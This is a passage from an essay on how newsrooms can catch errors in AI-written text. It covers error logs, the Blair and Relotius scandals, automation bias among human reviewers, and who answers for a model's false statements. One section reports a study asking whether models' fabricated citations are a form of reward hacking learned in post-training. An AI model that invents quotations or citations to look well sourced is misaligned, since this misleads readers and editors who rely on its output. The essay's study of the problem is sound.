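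A correction may also make the reporter more careful. Porlezza and colleagues think that even having a corrections column helps, because no journalist likes to be exposed in front of peers. Printing a correction doesn't change a model, so whatever caused the error will still be there for the next article unless someone changes the model, its instructions or its source material.

Suppose a chain of local newspapers uses a model to summarise 2,000 council meetings a year and tells it to include a quotation from the mayor in every summary. When the mayor hasn't spoken, the model sometimes invents one. If mayors stay silent at a tenth of the meetings, up to 200 summaries may contain an invented quotation. If an editor corrects only the summary that a reader complained about, as many as 199 others remain, and the same instruction will produce more next year.

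The editor should instead find out what the false quotation has in common with other outputs. He can search all 2,000 summaries for mayoral quotations that don't appear in the meeting transcripts and correct them. He can then change the instruction so that the model may leave the quotation out.

A correction is easier to test on a model than on a reporter, because the editor can run the same meetings through the model again with the new instruction and compare the results. The editor should also look for new errors, because a model told that it may omit quotations could start leaving out real ones.

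### What to record

Published corrections seldom contain enough information to prevent the next error. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* cites a study by two journalism professors at Iowa State University in which only 30% of corrections specified when the error happened. Very few described how it happened, and almost none said what the newspaper would do to prevent another.

Public databases of AI incidents have a different purpose. The summary in OECD's *Senior Journalist Suspended for Publishing AI-Generated Fake Quotes* (2026) names Vandermeersch, two of the tools he used and the countries affected. That is useful to someone counting such cases, but an editor trying to prevent the next one also needs to know which step produced the false quotations and why no one compared them with the sources. (The summary carries a label saying that AI generated it, so it needs checking as well.)

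A newsroom's own error log should have enough detail for someone else to find the cause of each error and test the fix. An entry for the council summaries might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The false text and the evidence against it | Quotation from the mayor; the recording shows that she was absent |
| How the error came to light | Random audit, seventh of 20 summaries |
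| Every place the text appeared | Website and two partner newspapers |
| What produced it | Model and version, full instructions, transcript supplied |
| When it entered the text | First draft |
| Why the checker missed it | He confirmed the date and the vote but didn't search the transcript |
| Other outputs with the same cause | 2,000 summaries searched, 140 more invented quotations found |
| What changed, and how it was tested | Quotation now optional; none invented in 300 repeated summaries |

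By the rule of three, the last entry means up to 1% of summaries like those in the test could still contain an invented quotation under the new instruction. That rate may be acceptable if a program also checks each quotation against the transcript before publication.

The log also needs an entry for every item the auditor checked and found correct, because readers can't calculate an error rate from the errors alone. Twelve errors would be alarming in 60 articles but very good in 6,000.

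An audit that includes correct articles as well as faulty ones also lets the newsroom measure how well its complaints system works. If the audit suggests that 200 articles a month contain an error and readers report 20 of them, the complaints system catches a tenth of the faulty articles. If complaints double the following month, an editor can check the audit to see whether more articles contained errors or readers reported a larger share of them.

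## Giving checkers time, authority and reason to object

An error log helps only if the people who need it see it and can act on it. In April 2002 Jonathan Landman, the metropolitan editor of The New York Times, wrote a memo about Jayson Blair, a young reporter on his staff: "We have to stop Jayson from writing for the Times. Right now." Within months Blair was another desk's lead reporter on the sniper attacks around Washington.

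### A warning that stopped at one desk

The memo had some effect. Rieder (2003) writes in *The Jayson Blair Affair* that the newspaper warned Blair he could lose his job, and that he took a leave. But nobody told the national editor or the Washington bureau about his record. When people raised serious questions about two of his sniper exclusives, his editors didn't ask who his anonymous sources were. One of his sniper articles, from 30 October 2002, had five anonymous sources, according to Nieman Reports' *The Siegal Committee Report*.

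Another newspaper, the San Antonio Express-News, finally exposed him. Its editor told the Times that Blair had copied parts of its article about the family of a soldier missing in Iraq, and the family later said he had never visited them. Blair resigned on 1 May 2003, and five Times reporters conducted 150 interviews to find out what he had done. They found that he had fabricated all or part of at least 36 stories in six months, according to Smith's *New York Times*, a report for the American broadcaster PBS. He used his phone and laptop to hide where he was, and took details from photographs to describe places he hadn't been.

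Howell Raines, the executive editor, told PBS that the system was "not set up to catch someone who sets out to lie". Charles Lane had said much the same about Stephen Glass, but Glass forged evidence for people who asked for it. The excuse is weaker for Blair's editors, who had not asked for the names of his sources. They had also missed complaints. Geneva Overholser, a former newspaper editor, told Smith that people at Kent State University had phoned the sports desk about Blair's work and said they never got an answer.

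The Times then set up a committee of more than two dozen people under Allan Siegal, an assistant managing editor, with three journalists from outside. Its 58-page report blamed the affair largely on editors who failed to communicate and did not respond to warning signs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Times to Add Ombudsman to Its Staff*. The report also described "a climate of isolation, intimidation, favoritism and unrelenting pressure". By then, Raines and his deputy had resigned. Raines's successor, Bill Keller, announced a public editor, who would hear readers' complaints and publish independent criticism of the newspaper. He also announced new senior editors to oversee standards and to supervise hiring and promotion.

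The same gap can occur with a model. One desk finds that a model invents quotations in meeting summaries and stops using it. The next week another desk, which hasn't heard about the problem, starts using it for the same task.

### What the Der Spiegel commission found

At Der Spiegel, Juan Moreno's warning about Claas Relotius reached the right editors, but they didn't believe it. In *The Relotius Scandal* (Fehrle), a member of the commission that investigated the case says that Moreno was a freelancer and Relotius the rising star, and that people suspected Moreno of competition and jealousy. Moreno said he was "running into walls". The editors could have tested his claim, whatever his motives, by phoning one of the people in the disputed article.

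The commission examined why the magazine had been so slow. Der Spiegel prized reportage above other kinds of journalism, which tempted writers to shape and embellish their stories. Nobody else could easily verify a reporter's research. In the reporters' department, people took mutual checking as a sign of mistrust, so asking a colleague for proof seemed like an accusation. Fehrle thinks other German newsrooms had the same weaknesses in varying degrees, and that honest editors elsewhere admitted it could have happened to them.

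Prizes made the problem worse, because juries rewarded well-told stories they hadn't checked. CJR's *Changes at Der Spiegel, soul-searching in German media* (2019) reports that one jury passed over Relotius in 2018. A judge later explained that there had been doubts about his article because it seemed "too perfect", but those doubts did not lead to his exposure.

Der Spiegel now requires reporters to document their research more fully and in a form others can verify. It also created an ombudsman's office, where the head of the legal department, a member of the checking department and the head of news follow up on tips about articles. Two editors who had worked closely with Relotius lost the promotions the magazine had promised them, although the commission held neither personally responsible for the fraud.

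Fehrle writes that if reporters follow the new rules, a case like this is "actually no longer possible", but she concedes that a pessimist might say only that faking now takes more effort. The pessimist is probably right, as Glass's thorough notes suggest. The new documentation protects the magazine only if someone contacts a few of the people named in it.

### When another safeguard makes things worse

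An essay in Nieman Reports counts well over 100 recommendations from the Times's committees and objects to them using normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed to explain disasters in complicated systems. When many parts affect each other, they can fail together in ways that nobody foresaw, and adding a safety device adds another part to that system. The Chernobyl disaster began when engineers disconnected automatic shutdown devices to test the backup power. Astronauts asked for an escape hatch on the Mercury spacecraft, and one hatch blew open by accident, which led to the loss of a capsule.

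Newsrooms face a more ordinary version of this danger, in which people take less care because they expect somebody else to check. Der Spiegel's checkers said some editors did this.

The benefit of a second check can disappear if the first checker becomes less careful. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person catches 80% of problems and an AI system catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, of problems, compared with the 20% that the person would miss alone. But if the person relaxes because the AI system is there and catches only half the problems, the two together miss 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, the same share that the person would have missed by working carefully alone.

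AI reviewers can also check less when told that a drafter is reliable. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a model reviewed AI-written briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When told the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, though it tended to check either everything or nothing. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The study tested one model on one kind of brief, but a note saying that an earlier round has approved the draft could easily have the same effect.

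Several AI reviews can still be useful if they are done separately. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when someone combines every system's objections.

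The objection from normal accident theory therefore applies mainly to successive rounds of AI review. A later reviewer may trust an earlier approval, and if each round also rewrites the text, it can add errors that earlier reviewers could not have seen. Both risks are smaller if every reviewer gets the same draft and evidence, nobody sees the others' verdicts, and nobody edits until all the objections are in.

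How the editor combines the verdicts also matters. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote missed even more as the number of voters grew. If most people overlook a rare problem, a majority vote overrules the few who notice it. If one objection were instead enough to send a claim for checking, three reviewers who each miss 51% of problems would all miss the same one only about 13% of the time, assuming their misses were unrelated. This rule would also produce more false alarms.

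### Nine minutes an article

The prolific Quartz reporter's output suggests how little time a reviewer may have. Waugh counted at least 52 articles under the reporter's name on 8 October 2026, and put the daily total at around 20,000 words. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about nine minutes for each article, including choosing the subject and producing the text.

Checking the 65 words about the Quillhaven library took 55 minutes. At that rate, checking 20,000 words would take about 282 hours, or 35 people working eight hours each. That estimate is too high, because most of the Quartz articles are rewrites of other publications' reports, and comparing an article with its source is quicker than finding evidence for every claim. But even at four times the speed, the work would need nine people.

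Lijo's paper also has a formula for how long checking is worthwhile. He treats it as a search in which the chance of not yet having found an error falls steadily with time. In his example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to sort out if it gets through. Checking then pays whenever the chance that a draft has an error exceeds 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best time to spend is

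5 × ln(chance of an error ÷ 0.85%) minutes

| Chance that the draft has an error | Best checking time |
|---|---|
| 30% | 18 minutes |
| 10% | 12 minutes |
| 5% | 9 minutes |
| 1% | 1 minute |

An editor who follows this rule will publish an error in about 0.85% of drafts whether the model errs in 30% of them or 1%, because he uses each improvement in the model to save time. Readers notice a better model only once its error rate falls below the threshold. If 0.85% is too high, the editor has to make errors easier to find, for example by having a program place each source passage beside the claim, or accept that preventing a published error is worth more than 600 minutes.

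The formula assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, and that the editor knows how often the model makes one. In the same example, an editor who thinks a model is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes a draft, but the errors he lets through leave him 33.5 minutes worse off overall. By the rule of three, he would have to check about 350 drafts without finding an error before he could safely stop checking.

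### How well people review model output

Even when people have enough time to check, they can approve false statements because a machine produced them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead someone to follow a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem the machine didn't flag.

The PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with them adequately, so only about one in three fixed a given error.

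Experience only partly protects checkers from bad AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The 30% error rate in the later suggestions may be far higher than a real product's, so the study is better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how often they get it.

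Errors that cause no visible failure are particularly hard to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it had a silent defect, which passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and many felt highly confident when they missed them. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. A fluent fabrication is also a silent defect, because it causes no visible failure when someone reads it.

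The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One of them said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it".

Some results are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public abandoned their own answer for a wrong AI suggestion 9.0% of the time, while cadets at the American military academy at West Point did so 3.9% of the time. Training may explain the difference, or the academy may attract people who are harder to sway. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone correcting a transcript usually has a recording or a memory of the conversation to compare it with, whereas most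 of the reviewers who did badly had to notice for themselves that something was wrong.

Reviewers also miss errors when no machine is advising them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw researchers had inserted, although GPT-4 could find it. An editor should therefore compare how often reviewers miss errors in AI drafts and in human drafts, to see how many of the misses are due to automation.

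### Keeping reviewers alert

One way to keep checkers looking is to make sure they regularly find something. Epping and colleagues tested this on a platform where people label medical images for rewards. A fifth of the images to be labeled showed an abnormal cell. The researchers mixed in test images with known answers and told people immediately whether they had labeled those correctly. People missed fewer abnormal cells in the other images when half of the test images showed one, rather than a fifth. They also missed fewer when asked for a probability instead of a yes or no.

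These were pictures of cells, not news reports, but an editor can copy the method by planting false statements in drafts and telling the checker afterwards which ones he missed. The editor can also use the results to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. Suppose the editor plants 20 errors, and the checker finds 16 of them along with 12 real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, he has found 80% of both, so the draft had about 15 real errors and about 3 remain. The editor should delete some facts as well as altering others, because every system in Litvak's test missed omissions. He also has to keep a list of the planted errors outside the draft and have a program confirm that each one is gone before publication.

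Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference. If the other models all miss a falsehood, a green light could also make a reviewer less careful about it.

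*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's answer if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. A checker in Quillhaven could therefore look up the vote in the official record before reading the model's figure. The same paper notes that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but help when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out. An editor should therefore ask a model for the exact passage that supports a claim instead of an explanation of why the claim is right.

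Objecting also needs to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If checkers can approve a claim with one click but have to fill in a form to reject it, they will let errors through because of the extra work.

How much pace matters is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds conflicting evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests the answer may depend on the task. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), fatigue limited how long people could keep trying to spot machine-written news. They were judging who wrote a text, not whether it was true, but regular breaks are a simple precaution for checkers too.

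### What writers and models gain by looking well sourced

A reporter who invents a good story risks his career, but he may win a promotion, or a prize from a jury that never phones his sources. Training could reward fabrication by a model in a similar way. Developers adjust the model towards answers that score well. If the scoring rewards answers that look well supported, and nobody checks the support, the model could learn to make it up.

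Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for, which here would mean citing more works without having real ones to cite. Naboulsi registered his predictions before questioning any model, then compared twelve checkpoints (saved versions) of openly available models from three families. Each family had a base version, taken right after pretraining, and three later versions from successive stages of post-training, in which developers teach a model to answer questions and follow instructions.

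The 900 questions covered American federal case law, science and medicine. Some were about well-known works, some were about obscure ones, and some had no correct citation. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for the obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model has probably not memorised it.

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base versions to 56.7% in the final ones. But it rose about as steeply for well-known works, so his main prediction failed. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected. He added three checkpoints, which raised that chance to 83%, and the prediction failed again.

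Changing the prompt gave a much clearer result. He asked the models each question as written, and again with a request for at least two citations.

| Estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation | Question alone | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base versions | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained versions | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 points in the post-trained versions and lowered it by 8.3 in the base versions, a difference of 47.8 points. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the post-trained versions fabricated much less when Naboulsi asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations. When he expanded the test to fifteen checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points. One of the added base models, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, as post-trained models did, and he couldn't explain why.

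One of the other base models cited something in only 5.3% of its answers, so it had few chances to invent a reference. The low figures for these models are not evidence of careful citation.

Naboulsi also built a simple program that scored answers on the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It scored the final version's answer higher than the base version's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 51.6%, close to an even split. The scores therefore depended mostly on the number of citations, and plausible authors and journals added almost nothing.

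Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. He never changed the reward during training, so he can't show that it caused the fabrication. A model that has learned to follow instructions may invent citations simply because someone asked for them. Most of the increase had also appeared by the first stage of post-training, when models learn from example answers and haven't yet been trained on people's preferences, which makes it harder to blame the preferences alone. The percentages are approximate, because an AI judge settled many of the cases and Naboulsi alone labelled the sample used to test the judge. The study included none of the leading commercial models.

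Editors can act on the result without knowing the cause. A model asked for "at least two sources" may give two even if they don't exist. When Naboulsi's prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Judging drafts by the length of their reference lists has the same flaw as the scoring program.

### Arrangements for a review team

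A checker needs the power to stop a text from being published as well as to comment on it. Rolling Stone's checker asked about the quotation that Ryan Duffin later denied, and her editors overruled her. A review team can set its publishing system to hold a draft by default while any claim is marked incorrect or not verifiable. A senior editor could override the hold, but only by writing a name and a reason beside the claim. Rules without such a hold are easy to ignore. The Siegal committee criticised the Times for relying too much on anonymous sources, yet shortly afterwards the essayist in Nieman Reports counted at least a dozen anonymous statements in one front-page article. He suggested keeping stories that broke the rule out of the newspaper.

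If the editor in charge dismisses a doubt, the checker needs someone else to take it to, preferably someone who gains nothing from publication. The reforms at the Times and Der Spiegel only partly met this need. The Times's public editor reported to the executive editor on a one-year contract, and Der Spiegel's head of news may have to consider complaints about his own department. A small team could use an editor from another desk, who should have someone independently check one disputed claim within a day instead of debating the checker's motives. If the doubt concerns a model, every desk that uses the model should hear the result.

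Readers also need a way to raise objections, since they have exposed so many of these cases. According to Waugh, the Quartz site gave no email address for its most prolific reporter.

Managers should plan checking time by the claim, because two articles of the same length can contain very different numbers of claims. The 12 claims in the Quillhaven paragraph took about four and a half minutes each. A checker who spends six hours a day on such claims can check about 78, or six and a half reports of 12 claims each. Two checkers can check 13 such reports a day. If the model writes 20, seven have to wait, unless the editor openly decides which claims to publish unchecked and tells readers.

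Finally, checkers should get credit for the errors they find. If a manager counts only the articles they clear, each objection makes their work look worse. Counting only objections would reward them for doubting everything. A fairer measure combines the share of planted errors they catch with the share of their objections that turn out to be right. The planted errors let checkers show that they were looking even when their drafts happen to be otherwise clean.

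Der Spiegel's reporters found it hard to check each other's work partly because doubting a colleague can insult them. Doubting a model doesn't insult it, but editors who wrote the instructions and liked the draft may still take the doubt personally. They should share the credit when a checker finds an error before publication, so that they have no reason to hope the checker finds nothing.

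## Deciding who answers for an error

Some false statements will reach print however well a newsroom checks, and somebody then has to explain them and make amends. A human writer is usually the first to answer. Ars Technica dismissed Benj Edwards over his false quotations, and Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch. An editor who uses a model can't hold it accountable this way, so the editor has to decide who answers in its place, and for what.

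### What accountability does for accuracy

Accountability means being open to questions about one's statements and bearing consequences if they are false. It supports accuracy through at least five mechanisms, and a model lacks some of them more completely than others.

| What accountability does | Does a model have it? | Who can supply it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deters invention | No, it has no career to protect | The developer, by training; the publisher, by making a person answer | Caution in situations that nobody trained for |
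| Lets an editor question the writer and demand notes | Only in form, because each answer is new output | Whoever runs the system, by keeping logs | The memory of someone who was there |
| Attaches a record to a name | Partly, since each version has a name | The publisher, with an error log; the developer, with published tests | A record that still applies after an update |
| Removes repeat offenders | Yes, an editor can stop using it | The publisher for its own staff, the developer for everyone | Little, if every desk hears about it |
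| Gives injured people someone to sue | No | The publisher, the user and perhaps the developer | Certainty about who pays |

Deterrence is the hardest to replace. A reporter who fears for his job has a reason not to invent a quotation, a document or anything else, including kinds of invention that no rule mentions. Training can make a model invent less, but the improvement may not extend to tasks unlike those in the training. An editor can write "you will be fired if you make up a quotation" in the instructions, and the output may even improve, since small changes of wording often affect it. But there is no dismissal behind the threat. (Nor did the risk of dismissal stop Stephen Glass or Claas Relotius.)

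Questioning works on people partly because they find it hard to keep a false story consistent. Victoria Goldiee hung up when Nicholas Hune-Brown pressed her about her interviews. A model will keep answering, and its tone doesn't help an editor judge whether the answers are true. An editor who would question a freelancer by phone therefore has to check the log instead.

A model's record could be more useful than a reporter's reputation. Relotius's prizes were no guide to his accuracy, but a newsroom can count how many quotations a particular version of a model got wrong on a particular task. A faulty version is also easier to remove, because its developer can withdraw it from every user in a day.

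A person harmed by a false statement can't collect damages from a program that owns nothing, but that could change. In July 2026 Delaware officials announced a plan for a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). An injured person could presumably sue such a firm, but could collect only as much as the firm owned, so without compulsory insurance the owners might keep few assets in it.

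### What a promise adds to evidence

Philosophers disagree about why we are entitled to believe what people tell us. On one view, a statement is evidence like any other. If people are usually right when they say a shop is closed, their saying so is a reason to believe it, much as a dark shop window is.

The assurance view holds that this leaves out what is distinctive about being told something. Angus Ross made an early case for it in *Why Do We Believe What We Are Told?* (1986). He argued that because a speaker chooses his words, he can't honestly offer them as a mere symptom of the facts, the way a doctor might point to a rash. Richard Moran developed the idea in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). A photograph can support a belief whatever anyone meant by it, but a person who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth and offers that as a reason to believe him. Edward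 Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) describes the speaker as inviting the listener's trust. If the statement is false, the listener has a complaint against the speaker.

This view supports a simple argument that models can't vouch for anything. Vouching for a statement requires taking responsibility for it, which means accepting that others may demand reasons and penalize you if it is false. A model can produce the words "I confirm that this quotation is accurate", which look like a promise. But the model faces no penalty if they are wrong and may have no record of them in a new conversation, so by this argument nobody has made a promise.

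A model makes no promises, but that may matter less than it seems. A thermometer makes none either, and we rely on it because someone has compared it with a better instrument and found that it is seldom wrong by more than a degree. Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) raises a related objection to the assurance view. Someone who overhears a reliable speaker through a wall can learn as much as the person in the room, although the speaker promised the eavesdropper nothing. If so, the belief is reasonable because the speaker is reliable, and a model whose reliability someone has measured could justify belief in the same way.

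A tested accuracy rate can justify believing a source, within limits. A thermometer's errors are small and similar, so one figure describes them. A model that gets 99% of its claims right may make its next error about a page number or about whether the mayor took a bribe, and an editor can't tell which from the accuracy rate. The rate also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test.

A model's reliability doesn't settle who should apologize when it gets something wrong about a person, but someone other than the model can promise to answer for its errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on a chatbot for the airline's rules on bereavement fares, and the chatbot was wrong. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. A newspaper that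 prints a model's sentence is in much the same position as the airline, because its readers never dealt with the model.

### A named person for every text

The most common rule in publishing is that a person must answer for everything published. In 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material and to apply their own judgement and the agency's sourcing standards to it. Medical journals reached a similar rule through authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, has said since 2023 that chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The people who submit the work are responsible for all of it, including anything AI helped to produce.

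These rules prevent the worst outcome, in which the reporter blames the tool, the publisher blames the reporter and the developer points to its terms of service. They also give the person who signs a reason to check.

Stanley Druckenmiller relied on the same principle when he defended his AI-assisted column in The Wall Street Journal on the grounds that his name was on it. This is a fairly good defence for an opinion column. Readers wanted to know what Druckenmiller thought about the bond market, he adopted the argument as his own, and they know who is responsible if it proves foolish. It is a much weaker defence of a fact, because a byline doesn't make a bond yield correct, and readers can't tell from it whether anyone looked the yield up.

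The penalties of 2026 suggest that publishers enforce the principle against writers. Berlingske sent its journalist home. Tobitt records that the Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it. After the false quotations in his book became public, Rosenbaum lost speaking events, and a podcast he had already recorded never ran. He accepted the blame, writing that he "should have caught" the errors.

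Rosenbaum could have caught the false quotations, too. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, and he texted her to confirm the corrected words for the new edition. He could have done that before the first edition. Edwards had Scott Shambaugh's post open, and Vandermeersch had the publications he cited. All three could have checked and didn't, so it was fair to hold them responsible, even if one thinks dismissal was too harsh for a man working with a fever.

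### Blame without control

Holding the person who signs responsible is less fair when they couldn't have found the error. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a moral crumple zone, because the person absorbs the blame as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash, protecting the reputation of the system and the company behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* describes accidents in highly automated systems, including the Air France crash of 2009 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Public blame fell on the human operators, although the design of the systems had left them with limited control or a poor picture of what was happening.

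A newsroom could easily hold someone responsible for errors they had no real chance to catch. The Quartz reporter whose byline appeared on more than 50 articles in a day had about nine minutes for each. If one contained an invented quotation, an editor could blame the reporter, but no one can produce an article and check it properly in nine minutes. Punishing the reporter would leave the pace unchanged, and the next person in the job would make the same mistakes.

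Whoever decided how much to publish with how many people also decided, in effect, that someone would sign articles without checking them. A defender of the rule might answer that a reporter can refuse to sign an article he can't check. Some can, but an employee who refuses 50 times a day won't keep the job for long, and the manager will find someone who signs.

The medical editors have a better rule. An author must agree to be accountable for the whole work by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy. A statistician can meet that duty even for a surgical section she couldn't have written, because it doesn't require her to guarantee that every sentence is true.

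It also helps to separate the question of who makes amends from the question of who did something wrong, which a byline combines. Suppose the newspaper in Quillhaven prints Mayor Farrowby's remark about her hardest vote, and the remark turns out to be invented. The newspaper owes her a correction however the error happened, because it chose to use the model and published the sentence. Whether the reviewer deserves blame depends on what he could have done. He deserves it if he had an afternoon and her phone number but never called. If his manager gave him nine minutes, the manager should explain why. If he marked the quotation as unconfirmed and an editor printed it anyway, as happened to the checker at Rolling Stone, the editor should answer for it, and the reviewer deserves some credit.

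Before anything goes wrong, a publisher should make sure that anyone who has to sign for a text has the time to check it, access to the evidence and the power to hold it back. If the publisher can't provide these, it should put its own name on the article and tell readers that no one has checked it. The embarrassment of admitting this might push the publisher to arrange proper checks.

### Whether holding people to account lowers error rates

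The case for naming a person assumes that people who must answer for errors make fewer of them. Scott Maier, who surveyed newspaper accuracy, writes in Nieman Reports that research shows error rates "fall markedly" when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and newsrooms hold reporters and editors accountable for mistakes. He cites no study for this. Even if error rates do fall, newsrooms that hold people accountable probably also recheck their work, and the rechecking could account for the whole drop.

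Maier's own figures cast doubt on the idea that fear of consequences keeps reporters accurate. Newspapers corrected so few of the flawed stories in his follow-up study that a reporter who made an error could expect to hear nothing more about it. He also quotes The Washington Post's ombudsman, Andy Alexander, who found hundreds of unanswered requests for corrections, a few dating from 2004. Alexander wrote that staff could ignore such requests "with little consequence" and that correction rates seldom came up in performance reviews. The Post then called in 30 editors and other staff for what it called remedial training, and the backlog shrank. Pressure from management evidently made people deal with errors faster, but we can't tell from this whether they made fewer.

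Better evidence comes from research on people who supervise machines. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. People who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, fell for the aid's mistakes less often than people who didn't expect to justify anything. This was a laboratory task, and checking an article is slower and involves more reading than monitoring a screen. Still, the study tested whether people who must answer for a result look harder at a machine's suggestions, which is what an editor wants to know.

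So the benefit of accountability probably transfers to the reviewer, if he has time to act on it, but there is no reason to expect it to transfer to the model. Naming the model in a byline or printing an apology from it would give nobody a reason to act differently.

A newsroom could use planted errors to test whether reviewers catch more when they have to answer for what they miss. It would give all reviewers the same drafts and the same amount of time, but tell a randomly chosen half that they will have to explain each planted error they miss. If both groups miss the same number, the manager should spend less effort on assigning blame and more on giving reviewers time.

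### Suing the developer

A second position is that the companies that build models should bear some of the liability. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Live Science, 2026), the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj calls on American courts to hold these companies accountable for harm. The main test so far has been defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, added two cases to his count of defamation claims over AI output in American courts, bringing the total to nine.

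| Case | What the output allegedly stated | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host faced a claim of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state's attorney general had sued a solar company | Sent back to state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
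| Grybniak's suits against Google and X | A federal court had ruled that a businessman committed fraud | Recently filed in June 2026 |
| Publishers v. Google, Munich | A publishing house ran subscription scams | Court barred the statements in May 2026; Google is challenging the ruling |

American websites usually escape such suits because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects them from liability for what their users post. A model's sentence isn't a user's post, and the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh, treats AI-generated content as outside that protection. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh reports that Goldberg, who reviewed his work on the subject, agreed that companies offering language models are much more exposed to liability than traditional platforms, but thought the outlook less grim than Volokh did.

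Mark Walters had a weak defamation case against OpenAI. A journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary wrongly included an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. The court ruled against Walters for three independent reasons: a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up, would not have taken the output as fact; Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault; and he had no damages to recover.

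Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The court answered that negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and that Walters's argument would make a developer liable for any error, however careful it had been. Goldman points out that judging care by industry standards would have its own problem, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets those standards.

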